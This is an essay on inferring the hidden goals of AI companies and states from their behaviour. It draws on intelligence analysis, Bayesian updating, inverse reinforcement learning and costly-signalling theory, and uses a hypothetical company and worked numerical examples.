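# Inferring the goals of AI developers and states from their behaviour

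## What it means to infer a goal that cannot be observed

Suppose a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models has promised to put safety ahead of speed. A regulator wants to know whether the company would slow down if that meant losing customers to a rival. The regulator does not sit in on board meetings, and the company would give the same answer to a direct question whether or not it meant its promise. So the regulator has to infer the answer from what the company says, spends, builds and releases. Governments have the same problem with each other, since officials in Washington and Beijing cannot watch the other side's leaders decide what to do with advanced AI.

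The problem is much older than AI. Most of the theory comes from international relations, where scholars study how states judge one another's goals, and from intelligence analysis, where analysts have to make such judgements as part of their job.

### Intention, motive and capability

The word "goal" is imprecise. An actor's *intention* is what it plans to do, its *motive* is why it wants to do it, and its *capability* is whether it can. The regulator is asking about an intention. Much of what people offer in reply (the founders are sincere, the founders are greedy) concerns motives, which are weaker evidence of intention than one might expect.

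The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief for the journal International Security, that a state that wants only security may plan to get it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. The same is true of AI companies. Founders who sincerely fear a catastrophe may plan to develop AI slowly, or as fast as possible so that nobody more careless gets there first. A company that cares only about money may also plan to hold a model back, because its lawyers expect lawsuits.

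An actor may also be unable to act on its goals, so its behaviour won't always reveal them. For example, a company with eight months of cash and a data-centre contract to pay for may fully intend to slow down and then find that it can't.

The regulator's question is also about the future. Rosato thinks future intentions are much harder to know than current ones, because leaders may be replaced or change their minds, and a new technology or a shift in power can change what looks sensible. Jack Zlotnick, who was a CIA analyst, describes the same difficulty in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders publicly gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick points out that even an analyst who believed them would not have taken the assurances as a permanent commitment, so they became weaker evidence about *current* Soviet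 policy with every month that passed. A safety pledge also becomes weaker evidence of current policy as it gets older.

In the company's case, there may not even be a plan to discover. If the board has never discussed what it would do when a rival pulls ahead, the company has only a disposition to react in one way or another, and the directors themselves could guess wrong about how it would react.

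### What outsiders can and cannot see

In his later work, Rosato sorts the available information into two kinds. Firsthand information is direct access to an actor's own ideas about how it will behave. Secondhand information consists of the actor's declarations, interests and actions, from which an observer has to infer those ideas. Secondhand information is plentiful. Irfan (2023), in a review of Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, notes that states publish grand strategies, defence reports and military doctrines. But most of this information fits both benign and malign plans, and Rosato concluded in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that great powers can never know one another's intentions with confidence.

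What counts as firsthand information depends on the actor. For a government, it is what a handful of leaders think and say to each other, and the closest an outsider can get is a diary, a set of minutes or an intercepted message. The equivalents for a company are board papers, internal chat and draft budgets that the finance department has not yet revised. Outsiders can also learn about a company from employees who resign and talk, and from documents that courts force it to hand over. A state cannot force a rival's foreign ministry to disclose documents in this way.

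An AI model is unusual because its internal workings can be recorded in full. Its developer can copy out every number inside it at every step of a computation, and so can anyone else if the developer has published the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets). But researchers have no dependable way to translate those numbers into anything like a belief or a plan, and so far can do it only in part. The model's explanation of its own reasons does not solve this problem, because that text is another output and should be treated as a declaration. Even a perfect reading of a model would not establish what its developer intended, because developers do not always get the behaviour they aim for.

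Outsiders mostly have secondhand information, and Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) offers a way to grade it. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile in an American political science journal, he combined Erving Goffman's work on how people stage impressions in everyday life with Thomas Schelling's on bargaining. A *signal* is a statement or action that the sender uses to shape what others believe, and its meaning depends on a shared understanding. Diplomatic notes and press releases are examples, and both honest senders and liars can produce them. An *index* is evidence that observers believe the actor cannot easily manipulate, because faking it would require too much sacrifice or because it is bound up with what the actor is. A company's blog post about caution is a signal, while the share of its computing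 power that it gives to safety research would be closer to an index, if an outsider could find it out.

That definition depends on what observers think, but an index works only while they are right that nobody is managing it. Once the actor learns what they are watching, it has a reason to manage it. If regulators began to count safety staff, for example, a company could quickly move engineers into a department with "safety" in its name. The two categories also overlap, since an actor can do something expensive in order to be believed (a costly signal).

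When one side misreads another's goals, its response can lead the other to misread it in turn. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term *security dilemma* for a situation in which steps that one side takes for its own safety look threatening to the other. Suppose that two governments each want only to avoid falling behind in military AI. One funds a large computing centre as insurance. The other cannot tell insurance from preparation for attack, so it builds a larger one, which seems to the first government to confirm its fears. Rosato describes this as an action-reaction spiral. In his account, uncertainty about the other side's plans and a clear view of its forces are enough to start the spiral, even if neither side has aggressive plans.

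### Whether a company or a state has goals at all

The discussion so far has treated "the company" and "the state" as if they had minds. Irfan objects to the same habit in Rosato's book. Only individuals have intentions, so Irfan asks whether, and exactly how, the intentions of a group of top leaders add up to the intention of a state.

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, contains the best-known set of alternatives. His three models can be applied to a hypothetical AI company's decision to postpone the release of its strongest AI system by two months.

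In the unitary-actor model, the company is a single decision-maker, and the observer asks what goal would make a two-month delay sensible. The goal could be to avoid harm, to avoid a lawsuit, or to let a rival launch first and make the mistakes.

On the model of organisational routine nobody chose the delay as such. The company has a rule that a certain set of tests must finish before launch, the testing team had a backlog, and the calendar did the rest. An observer who credits the leadership with restraint is then reading a queue as a value. (The rule is still evidence of something, since somebody adopted it and nobody waived it.)

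On the bargaining model, the head of safety wanted six months, the head of product wanted none, and the finance chief wanted the launch finished before the next funding round. They settled on two months, though perhaps none of them thought that was the right answer.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the company acted as a unitary actor, it should delay again whenever the same aim is at stake. If the delay came from routine, another delay depends on whether the next model is held up by the same tests. If it came from bargaining, another delay depends on who leaves the company, and there may be none if the head of safety is gone.

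The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that talk of a company's goals is often more than shorthand, even though Allison's second and third models can make it look like nothing more. On their account, something is an agent if it has a picture of how things are and aims for how they should be, and acts on the two together with reasonable consistency. A group can meet that standard, and its attitudes then need not match those of its members. List and Pettit's main argument uses a puzzle about voting, which can be applied to the same invented decision. Three directors agree that the company should delay if the model is dangerous *and* a delay would reduce the danger.

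| | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay help? | So, delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority votes are not, because majorities accept both reasons for delay while a majority rejects the delay itself. A board that has to explain itself to investors and regulators must resolve this inconsistency, and one obvious way is to vote on the reasons and accept whatever follows from them. The company then delays, although two of its three directors oppose it.

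Firsthand information about the directors alone would not settle the matter, because a spy who had read all three of their diaries but did not know how the board votes would have predicted the wrong decision. The example does not show that every company is an agent in List and Pettit's sense. Some are closer to the bargaining between individuals that Allison describes, with no policy that outlasts the people involved. How far a company has intentions of its own is partly an empirical question, and the most useful check is whether its conduct stays the same when its personnel change.

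### How far evidence should move belief

Whichever picture is right, the regulator can put its question as two rival hypotheses: the company would slow down at a cost to itself, or it would not. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should shift the odds between them. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the hypotheses and $E$ for the evidence:

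$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The new odds equal the old odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Richards Heuer gives the example of a fever in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a manual that the CIA published in 1999. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause one.

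The numbers in this example are invented. The regulator starts at even odds that the company would slow down. It thinks a company that would slow down has a 0.9 chance of publicly promising caution, and one that would not has a 0.6 chance, since promises are good publicity. It thinks the chance of delaying a profitable release over a safety worry in a given year is 0.6 for the first kind of company and 0.1 for the second.

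| What the regulator sees | Chance if it would slow down | Chance if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of caution | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| No promise | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| A costly delay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| No costly delay | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 31% |

The promise moves belief by only ten points, although it fits the hopeful hypothesis very well (0.9). The delay fits it less well (0.6) but moves belief by thirty-six points, because a company of the other sort would rarely have delayed. The rows for what did not happen are easy to forget, but on these numbers silence is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the promise is for it, because nearly every company that would slow down makes the promise.

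Zlotnick's colleagues objected that the numbers were made up and that analysts would never agree on them. He reports the Bayesian reply that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, but the disagreement is harder to see. That seems right, though careful arithmetic based on a bad guess still produces a bad estimate.

Suppose next that ten newspapers report the company's promise. The probability that the company would slow down is still 60%. Once the chief executive has made the speech, the papers will cover it whether or not she meant it, so each report after the first has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A reader who mistakenly treated the ten reports as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and get about 58 to 1, or 98% confidence.

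Extra reports can remove doubt about whether she made the speech at all. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, an account of a CIA experiment that began in 1967, Zlotnick accounts for this doubt by raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the report's reliability. One item was a secondhand story that a Cuban official, Che Guevara by one account, had angrily promised that Cuba would soon be the "buckle" in the West's belt of bases. The analysts gave it a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 55%. Perfect confirmation would have raised it to 60%, and further reports of the same promise could not have raised it any higher.

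Ten different speeches on one theme are hardly better evidence than one, because a company that has settled on a message repeats it. As a working rule, Zlotnick counted broadcasts on the same propaganda theme as a single unit of evidence, and Heuer's chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* similarly warns that many related reports may be no more informative than one.

Weak evidence adds up when the pieces are independent. Zlotnick illustrates this with a box of poker chips that is either 60% red or 40% red. Each red chip that a gambler draws and puts back has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, like the promise, and each blue chip cancels a red one. After twelve reds and eight blues, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the box is 60% red. After fifty-six reds and forty-four blues, they are about 130 to 1. In *Against Optimism*, Rosato considers the claim that many weak clues can together be a dependable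 guide to a state's intentions. The arithmetic allows this if the clues are independent, rather than repeated reports of the same event.

People also draw conclusions that are too weak for their evidence. In experiments at the University of Michigan that Zlotnick describes, subjects judged pieces of evidence about an imaginary international crisis one at a time. When those judgements together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the subjects typically put the odds at 2 to 1.

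Some facts that look like evidence about an actor are really influences on it. President Kennedy warned several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped to deter the Soviets, so the warnings mattered mainly because they might lower the odds that missiles were coming. Someone applying Bayes' rule mechanically might instead raise the odds, reasoning that such warnings are likelier if missiles are coming. A regulator's public threat to fine a reckless company raises the same difficulty. In these cases, Zlotnick advises judging the effect on the odds directly.

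The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. The CIA experiment replayed the months before the missile crisis, beginning in January 1962 with odds of ten to one against the Soviets shipping strategic missiles. The evidence brought the odds down to three to one against by mid-September and to even money by the end of the first week of October, though the missiles were in fact on their way. Intelligence collection had been massive, but it covered few separate subjects, so the odds had few chances to move and the initial guess kept much of its influence. The starting odds can matter as much when judging an AI company. If two regulators see both the promise and the costly delay and treat them as independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 9. The regulator who began at even odds ends at 90%, and the one who began at ten to one against ends at 47%. Zlotnick suggested that in such cases an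 analyst might do best to report how far the evidence had shifted the odds, which is the same for both regulators.

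## Why the same behaviour fits many different goals

Different goals often make the same behaviour equally likely. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so observing the behaviour is not evidence for one goal over another. Even an observer with a complete record of an actor's behaviour can therefore be unable to identify the actor's goals.

Tarnbrook, a hypothetical AI company, has built three models in two years. Each time, it waited two months before release while outside testers examined the model. The regulator wants to know what Tarnbrook's goal was so that it can predict what the company will do when a rival is about to overtake it.

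### Reading preferences from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study preferences without guessing what people are thinking. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she has revealed a preference for tea. An economist who sees enough consistent choices can rank her preferences. Older theories started with what people wanted, such as pleasure, and worked out what they would choose. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choices instead, and that the ranking only represents those choices formally, without reference to motives. According to Martins, the economist Amartya Sen calls this the "internal consistency" approach, because it compares choices only with other choices.

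By this standard, Tarnbrook prefers waiting to releasing at once. But Sen (1973) objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that people may also choose out of moral duty, social custom or concern for others, so their choices need not show what they prefer. Choices also depend on beliefs and constraints. The shopper may have thought the coffee had run out. Tarnbrook may have waited because it wanted a safer model, because its lawyers wrongly believed the law required a delay, or because it had no servers to run the model on.

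Hédoin reports in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* that some later defenders of the theory, the "neo-Samuelsonians", consider Sen's arguments harmless. Their view is reasonable if a preference is only a summary of choices, since a summary can be accurate whatever the motives were. But the regulator needs to know which of the possible causes of the three waits will still apply when the rival appears, and a summary of the waits doesn't include that.

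### Working backwards to a reward

Computer scientists have a more exact version of the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the machine learns to collect the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse task of recovering the reward function from behaviour. This is useful when people can do something but can't say what they are aiming for. In his lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what a person is optimising when they ride a bicycle.

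In the standard set-up, the observer knows the situations the agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. The observer also knows the agent's *policy*, meaning which action it takes in each situation, and assumes that this policy is optimal for the agent or close to it. From this, the observer infers a reward function that would make the policy optimal.

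There are always many reward functions under which an agent's behaviour is optimal. One of them gives zero reward for everything. If nothing matters to an agent, every policy is equally good, so whatever it does is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents that do care about something, because an indifferent agent may behave just as they do.

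The goal remains ambiguous even if the observer rules out indifference. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. The obvious explanation is that the agent gets a large reward at x and nothing elsewhere, but it would take the same path if it also got a small reward for each step that brought it closer. Similarly, waiting serves Tarnbrook whether it values a safe model, a certificate from the testers, or headlines about its caution.

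Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, doesn't change what the agent does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an observer often doesn't need to identify a unique reward, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. If the regulator only wants to predict Tarnbrook's next ordinary release, it doesn't need to find out whether the company cares about safety or headlines. But if those two goals would lead to different decisions when a rival is about to pull ahead, the regulator does need to know which one the company has.

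### Agents that are bad at getting what they want

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair that satisfies

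$$p(R)=\pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner produces that policy whatever the reward. Observing an agent's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

The following table shows three versions of Tarnbrook, with invented values.

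| Version of Tarnbrook | Value of waiting | Value of releasing now | How it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the option it values most | waits |
| Anti-rational | 0 | 1 | takes the option it values least | waits |
| Constrained | 0 | 5 | has no free servers for two months | waits |

The constrained company behaves like the planner in the proof, since it would wait whatever its values were. The regulator could expose it by watching what happens when servers become available, but no observation would expose the anti-rational company. That company has the opposite values to the rational company and the opposite way of deciding. The two reversals cancel out, so it does what the rational company does in every situation.

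Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't solve the problem, though most people would do so and dismiss the anti-rational company as absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program for the anti-rational company needs little more than two extra minus signs. One of the shortest programs rewards Tarnbrook for each thing it does and for nothing else, which fits its behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

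A realistic account of people would need a much longer program, because it would have to include their biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is plausible but unproven. The proofs about the short programs also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no settled definition.

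People nonetheless infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. One of these is that companies mostly try to get what they want and are moderately good at it. This assumption lets us dismiss the anti-rational Tarnbrook, but not the constrained one or one that acted on a false belief, and the last two cases are far more common in practice.

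The conclusion also depends on how competent the observer assumes the actor is. An observer who thinks Tarnbrook's managers are brilliant will interpret each of their blunders as part of a plan. Observers' assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

### Forecasting without knowing the goal

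Perhaps the regulator could predict what Tarnbrook will do without inferring its goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer can predict an AI system's behaviour. They make the generous assumptions that the system has an internal model of cause and effect, that it takes whichever option has the best expected score according to that model, and that the observer can see the score. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. So the observer knows the goal, and only some of the system's beliefs are hidden.

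Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Of the patients it has seen, 40% do well on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. The outcome also depends on blood pressure. Now the AI has to treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had naturally. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit all the earlier data exactly:

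| Internal model | Expected to do well on treatment 0 | Expected to do well on treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | treatment 0 |

The models can differ because the data cover only patients who had that blood pressure naturally. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if a drug brought their blood pressure to that level, so each model relies on its own assumption about their response.

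Bellot and colleagues then derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, where outcomes are either good or bad and nothing else is known about the patient, the observer can rule out option $B$ if and only if there is some option $A$ for which

$$P_A(\text{good},z)+P_B(\text{bad},z)>1$$

Here $z$ is the condition that somebody will now impose, and $P_A(\text{good},z)$ is the share of all past cases under $A$ in which $z$ held and the outcome was good. In the medical example, the sum for ruling out treatment 0 is 0.6 and the sum for ruling out treatment 1 is 0.2, so the observer can rule out neither. The AI might believe that treatment 1 is 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0, or 80 points better.

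Neither term in the formula can be larger than the share of cases in which $z$ held. So if $z$ was equally common under both options, the sum can exceed 1 only if $z$ held in more than half of all past cases. Under these assumptions, an observer can't exclude anything when the imposed condition used to be rare.

Seeing the AI in several environments can narrow the range, as can knowing something about the causes at work, for example that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about its patients has changed but not how, its past behaviour excludes nothing. Weaker assumptions widen the range. Suppose the AI pursues a proxy for the score, such as its own idea of health. If the proxy agrees with at least 90% of the good outcomes, the range grows slightly. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy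 relates to the score, the past data become useless for predicting the AI's choice.

Bellot and colleagues also consider whether the system "intends" to be fair, in the sense that its model predicts that a patient's outcome would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group. No behaviour can prove or disprove this, because it depends on what the system believes would have happened in a situation that never occurred.

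The generous assumptions don't hold for Tarnbrook, because its directors may have false beliefs and the regulator can't see what they are trying to maximise. All three waits took place when no rival was close, so they are weak evidence about what Tarnbrook would do if one were. Still, these bounds are worst cases that allow for every internal model consistent with the data. A regulator with good reason to think some of those models are unlikely can predict more than the bounds suggest.

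### Whether there is a goal to find

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that attributing beliefs and goals to something could help predict its behaviour, even if nobody had located them inside it. Someone taking this approach, which he called the *intentional stance*, treats the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, works out what it should do given those, and sees if it does. Bellot and colleagues borrow his example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears might act as the climate changes, whether or not the bear has that belief.

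*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that if goals are like this, nobody can measure them objectively. It criticises a proposed measure that scores a system by how well assuming it pursues a given goal helps an observer predict its behaviour. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze gets a high score, and one that wanders at random gets a low one. But if there is no cheese, all routes are equally good and every mouse scores zero, even if it wants cheese.

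Suppose a mouse goes to a piece of cheese. It might want that piece or any piece. It might be hungry, or it might want to stop another mouse from eating. Rajcic and Søgaard think an observer can always make the description of a goal more specific in this way, and that behaviour seldom settles how specific it should be. Similarly, Tarnbrook might want safe models, safe models only if they are also profitable, or safe models only until its shares go on sale.

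If there are two mice and one moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and its own best move depends on which is true. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Companies racing each other face the same problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether examining a network's internals would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify the task from each network's raw parameters. It did no better than chance. The networks were tiny and researchers have better methods than analysing raw parameters, so this result doesn't show that the approach is hopeless.

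A follower of Dennett can accept most of this. On that view, attributing a goal is justified if it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives, and it doesn't have to measure a hidden object. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using goals as a heuristic as long as people state their assumptions and use the method where it is suitable. That seems enough to justify talking about Tarnbrook's goals. But Dennett's view also allows several interpretations to be equally good if they predict equally well. The regulator faces this problem, because "Tarnbrook wants safety" and "Tarnbrook wants to look safe" have both predicted correctly all three times.

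### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

Some people would say the regulator is making this too complicated. The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, which he used in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and in a 2001 lecture published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). Beer saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system was designed to produce exactly the outputs it does. On this view, if Tarnbrook's testers kept missing dangerous faults, the purpose of the testing would be to miss them.

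In a 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued against the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure as many as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian army has spent years in a stalemate because both it and its enemy are trying to win. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving passengers.

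In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (short for "the purpose of a system is what it does"), Alexander adds a test based on prediction. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. If we assume that it is trying to keep them out, we can predict that it will question security staff and intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, we have no idea what it will do next. This seems decisive against the strong version of the maxim, and it is also a good example of the intentional stance.

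*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a more exact way to separate goals from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would be just as happy to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, too. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer would pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would do so, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The same test works for the buses. New York would have no reason to run them if its passengers could already get everywhere, but it would still run them if the carbon dioxide were going to be emitted anyway.

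Ward and colleagues show that an observer can apply this test to behaviour alone if the agent responds optimally to every such change, but organisations often don't. A company may keep a testing rule for years after the reason for it has gone, and an observer using the test would then wrongly conclude that the reason never mattered.

Alexander accepts a weaker version of the maxim. If a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, observers should consider that it may be succeeding at some hidden purpose. The failure is stronger evidence of a hidden purpose if the people in charge knew about it and could have fixed it. If Tarnbrook's managers learned that their testers were missing dangerous faults, had the money to replace them, and kept them for two more years, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the testing was for publicity.

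### What narrows the possibilities

The regulator learns more by seeing how Tarnbrook acts under different constraints. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that an observer can recover a reward function up to a constant by watching two agents who share it, if they differ in the right way in their patience or in the effects of their actions. The theorem applies to agents who choose partly at random but favour better options, so how often they choose the second-best option shows how close it is to the best. The observer also needs accurate estimates of the agents' behaviour, which three product launches can't provide.

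The idea still works informally. If new servers arrive and Tarnbrook keeps waiting for two months, a lack of servers becomes a poor explanation. China's smaller computing clusters are similarly ambiguous, since they could result from a lack of interest or a lack of chips. The theorem requires the goal to stay fixed while the circumstances change, which is hard to guarantee with a company because new servers may come with new investors who have their own goals.

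A situation in which Tarnbrook's possible aims conflict is more informative than any number of situations that satisfy them all. The clearest case would be a dangerous fault that outsiders couldn't discover on their own and that would take months to repair. A company that wanted safety would repair the fault first, while one that only wanted to look safe would release the model anyway. But outsiders wouldn't hear about such a fault unless somebody leaked it. A more practical case is a safety measure that makes the company unpopular, such as removing a feature that customers love and journalists have praised. A company that cared only about its image would be less likely to do that.

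The regulator also needs evidence about what Tarnbrook believed. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to cause it that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, releasing a model that later did serious harm would be reckless if Tarnbrook's managers had seen alarming test results, but might be an honest mistake if they hadn't.

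This evidence has to come from somewhere other than the release. An observer who infers from the release that Tarnbrook thought the model was safe has already assumed that Tarnbrook cares about safety. Dated test results or a warning to lenders would be better evidence. Alexander makes a similar point about President Biden's ban on sending Nvidia's advanced chips to China. From the ban alone, an observer couldn't tell whether Biden wanted to slow down Chinese AI, hurt Nvidia's chief executive, or help China's campaign against video game addiction. Alexander rules out the less plausible explanations by considering what Biden said, who had lobbied him, and what an observer can learn about policymakers' thinking from international relations journals.

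## Costly signals and when they separate one kind of actor from another

The regulator may have to wait years for a situation where Tarnbrook's possible aims conflict. But if Tarnbrook wants people to believe that it is restrained, it can do something now that a less restrained company would be unwilling to do. Scholars who study such signals use the word *type* for the sender's hidden characteristic that observers are trying to infer. Suppose there are two types of company. A restrained one would slow down for safety even if a rival was about to overtake it, and an aggressive one wouldn't.

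### Why talk is cheap

Tarnbrook's easiest option is to promise to be careful. This is *cheap talk*, a statement that is equally easy to make whatever the speaker intends. If the regulator went easy on every company that made the promise, aggressive companies would make it too, and it would no longer help the regulator tell them from careful ones.

The problem is less serious when the speaker and the listener want similar things. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Robert Trager credits the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel with showing that communication can be more precise when the players' interests are more closely aligned. If Tarnbrook finds that foreign hackers are attacking both its servers and the regulator's, it has no reason to lie about how they got in.

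Talk can also be informative when interests conflict, provided that lying can indirectly harm the liar. If a state bluffs too often, others may not believe its next threat. Trager describes another risk in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, which is that a threat can dangerously change how another state sees the sender. A government that makes a threat anyway shows that it cares about the outcome.

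In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), Brandon Yoder of the Australian National University describes a model by Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. If a state says one issue matters more, its claim is believable because it gives up its chance of concessions on the other. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible.

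Most of these mechanisms do more to make threats credible than promises of caution. Tarnbrook doesn't provoke anyone by promising to be careful, and it doesn't have to give up one promise to make another. Reputation could still keep it honest, but only if the regulator would find out about a broken promise and Tarnbrook would still need the regulator's trust when that happened.

### The condition for separation

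Suppose Tarnbrook invites government inspectors into its laboratories and lets them delay any release. If the regulator trusts the company as a result, it will drop a plan to restrict the company's growth. That is worth 10, in arbitrary units, to the company whether it is restrained or aggressive. The inspectors cost a restrained company only 4, because it would have delayed dangerous releases anyway. They cost an aggressive company 12, because they hold up releases it would otherwise have made.

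Only the restrained company will invite them. In general, a signal separates the two types if

$$V_R>C_R\quad\text{and}\quad V_A<C_A$$

where $V$ is the value of being trusted, $C$ is the cost of the signal, and the subscripts stand for the restrained and aggressive types. Now suppose that the restrictions would have stopped an aggressive company from building a system that let it take over its whole market. Being trusted is then worth 100 to it.

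| Type | Value of being trusted | Cost of the inspectors | Gain from inviting them | Invites them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 10 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | −2 | no |
| Aggressive, with a larger prize | 100 | 12 | 88 | yes |

With the smaller prize, only a restrained company invites the inspectors, so its decision whether to invite them proves which type it is. With the larger prize, both types invite the inspectors, which game theorists call *pooling*. The invitation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, although the inspectors are as strict and expensive as before.

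The regulator could demand stricter inspections, but this might not help. If inspections always cost an aggressive company three times as much as a restrained one, deterring an aggressive company with a prize of 100 means imposing a cost of more than 33 on the restrained company. Trust is still worth only 10 to the restrained company, so it would refuse the inspections too.

The example also shows that a costly signal isn't necessarily a good one. Yoder points out that the signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but may cost an honest one nothing. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but employers can still learn from it because its cost varies with how productive the worker is.

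Aggressive companies will also look for ways to make the signal cheaper. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how difficult it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show. If an aggressive Tarnbrook can move its riskiest work to a building the inspectors don't know about, inspections may cost it 5 instead of 12, and it will invite the inspectors even for the smaller prize.

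Real companies don't fall neatly into two types, and the regulator doesn't know their costs. A signal will therefore seldom prove anything, but it can still have a high likelihood ratio.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Political scientists call this punishment an *audience cost*. Leaders can also *sink costs* by using up resources at once, whether or not they later follow through, as they do when they mobilise troops.

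Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. The sender incurs a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, but incurs a tied-hands cost later and only if it breaks its word. That leaves two other combinations. The sender incurs an *installment cost* in the future, whatever it does. It incurs a *reducible cost* now but can recover at least part of it by keeping its word.

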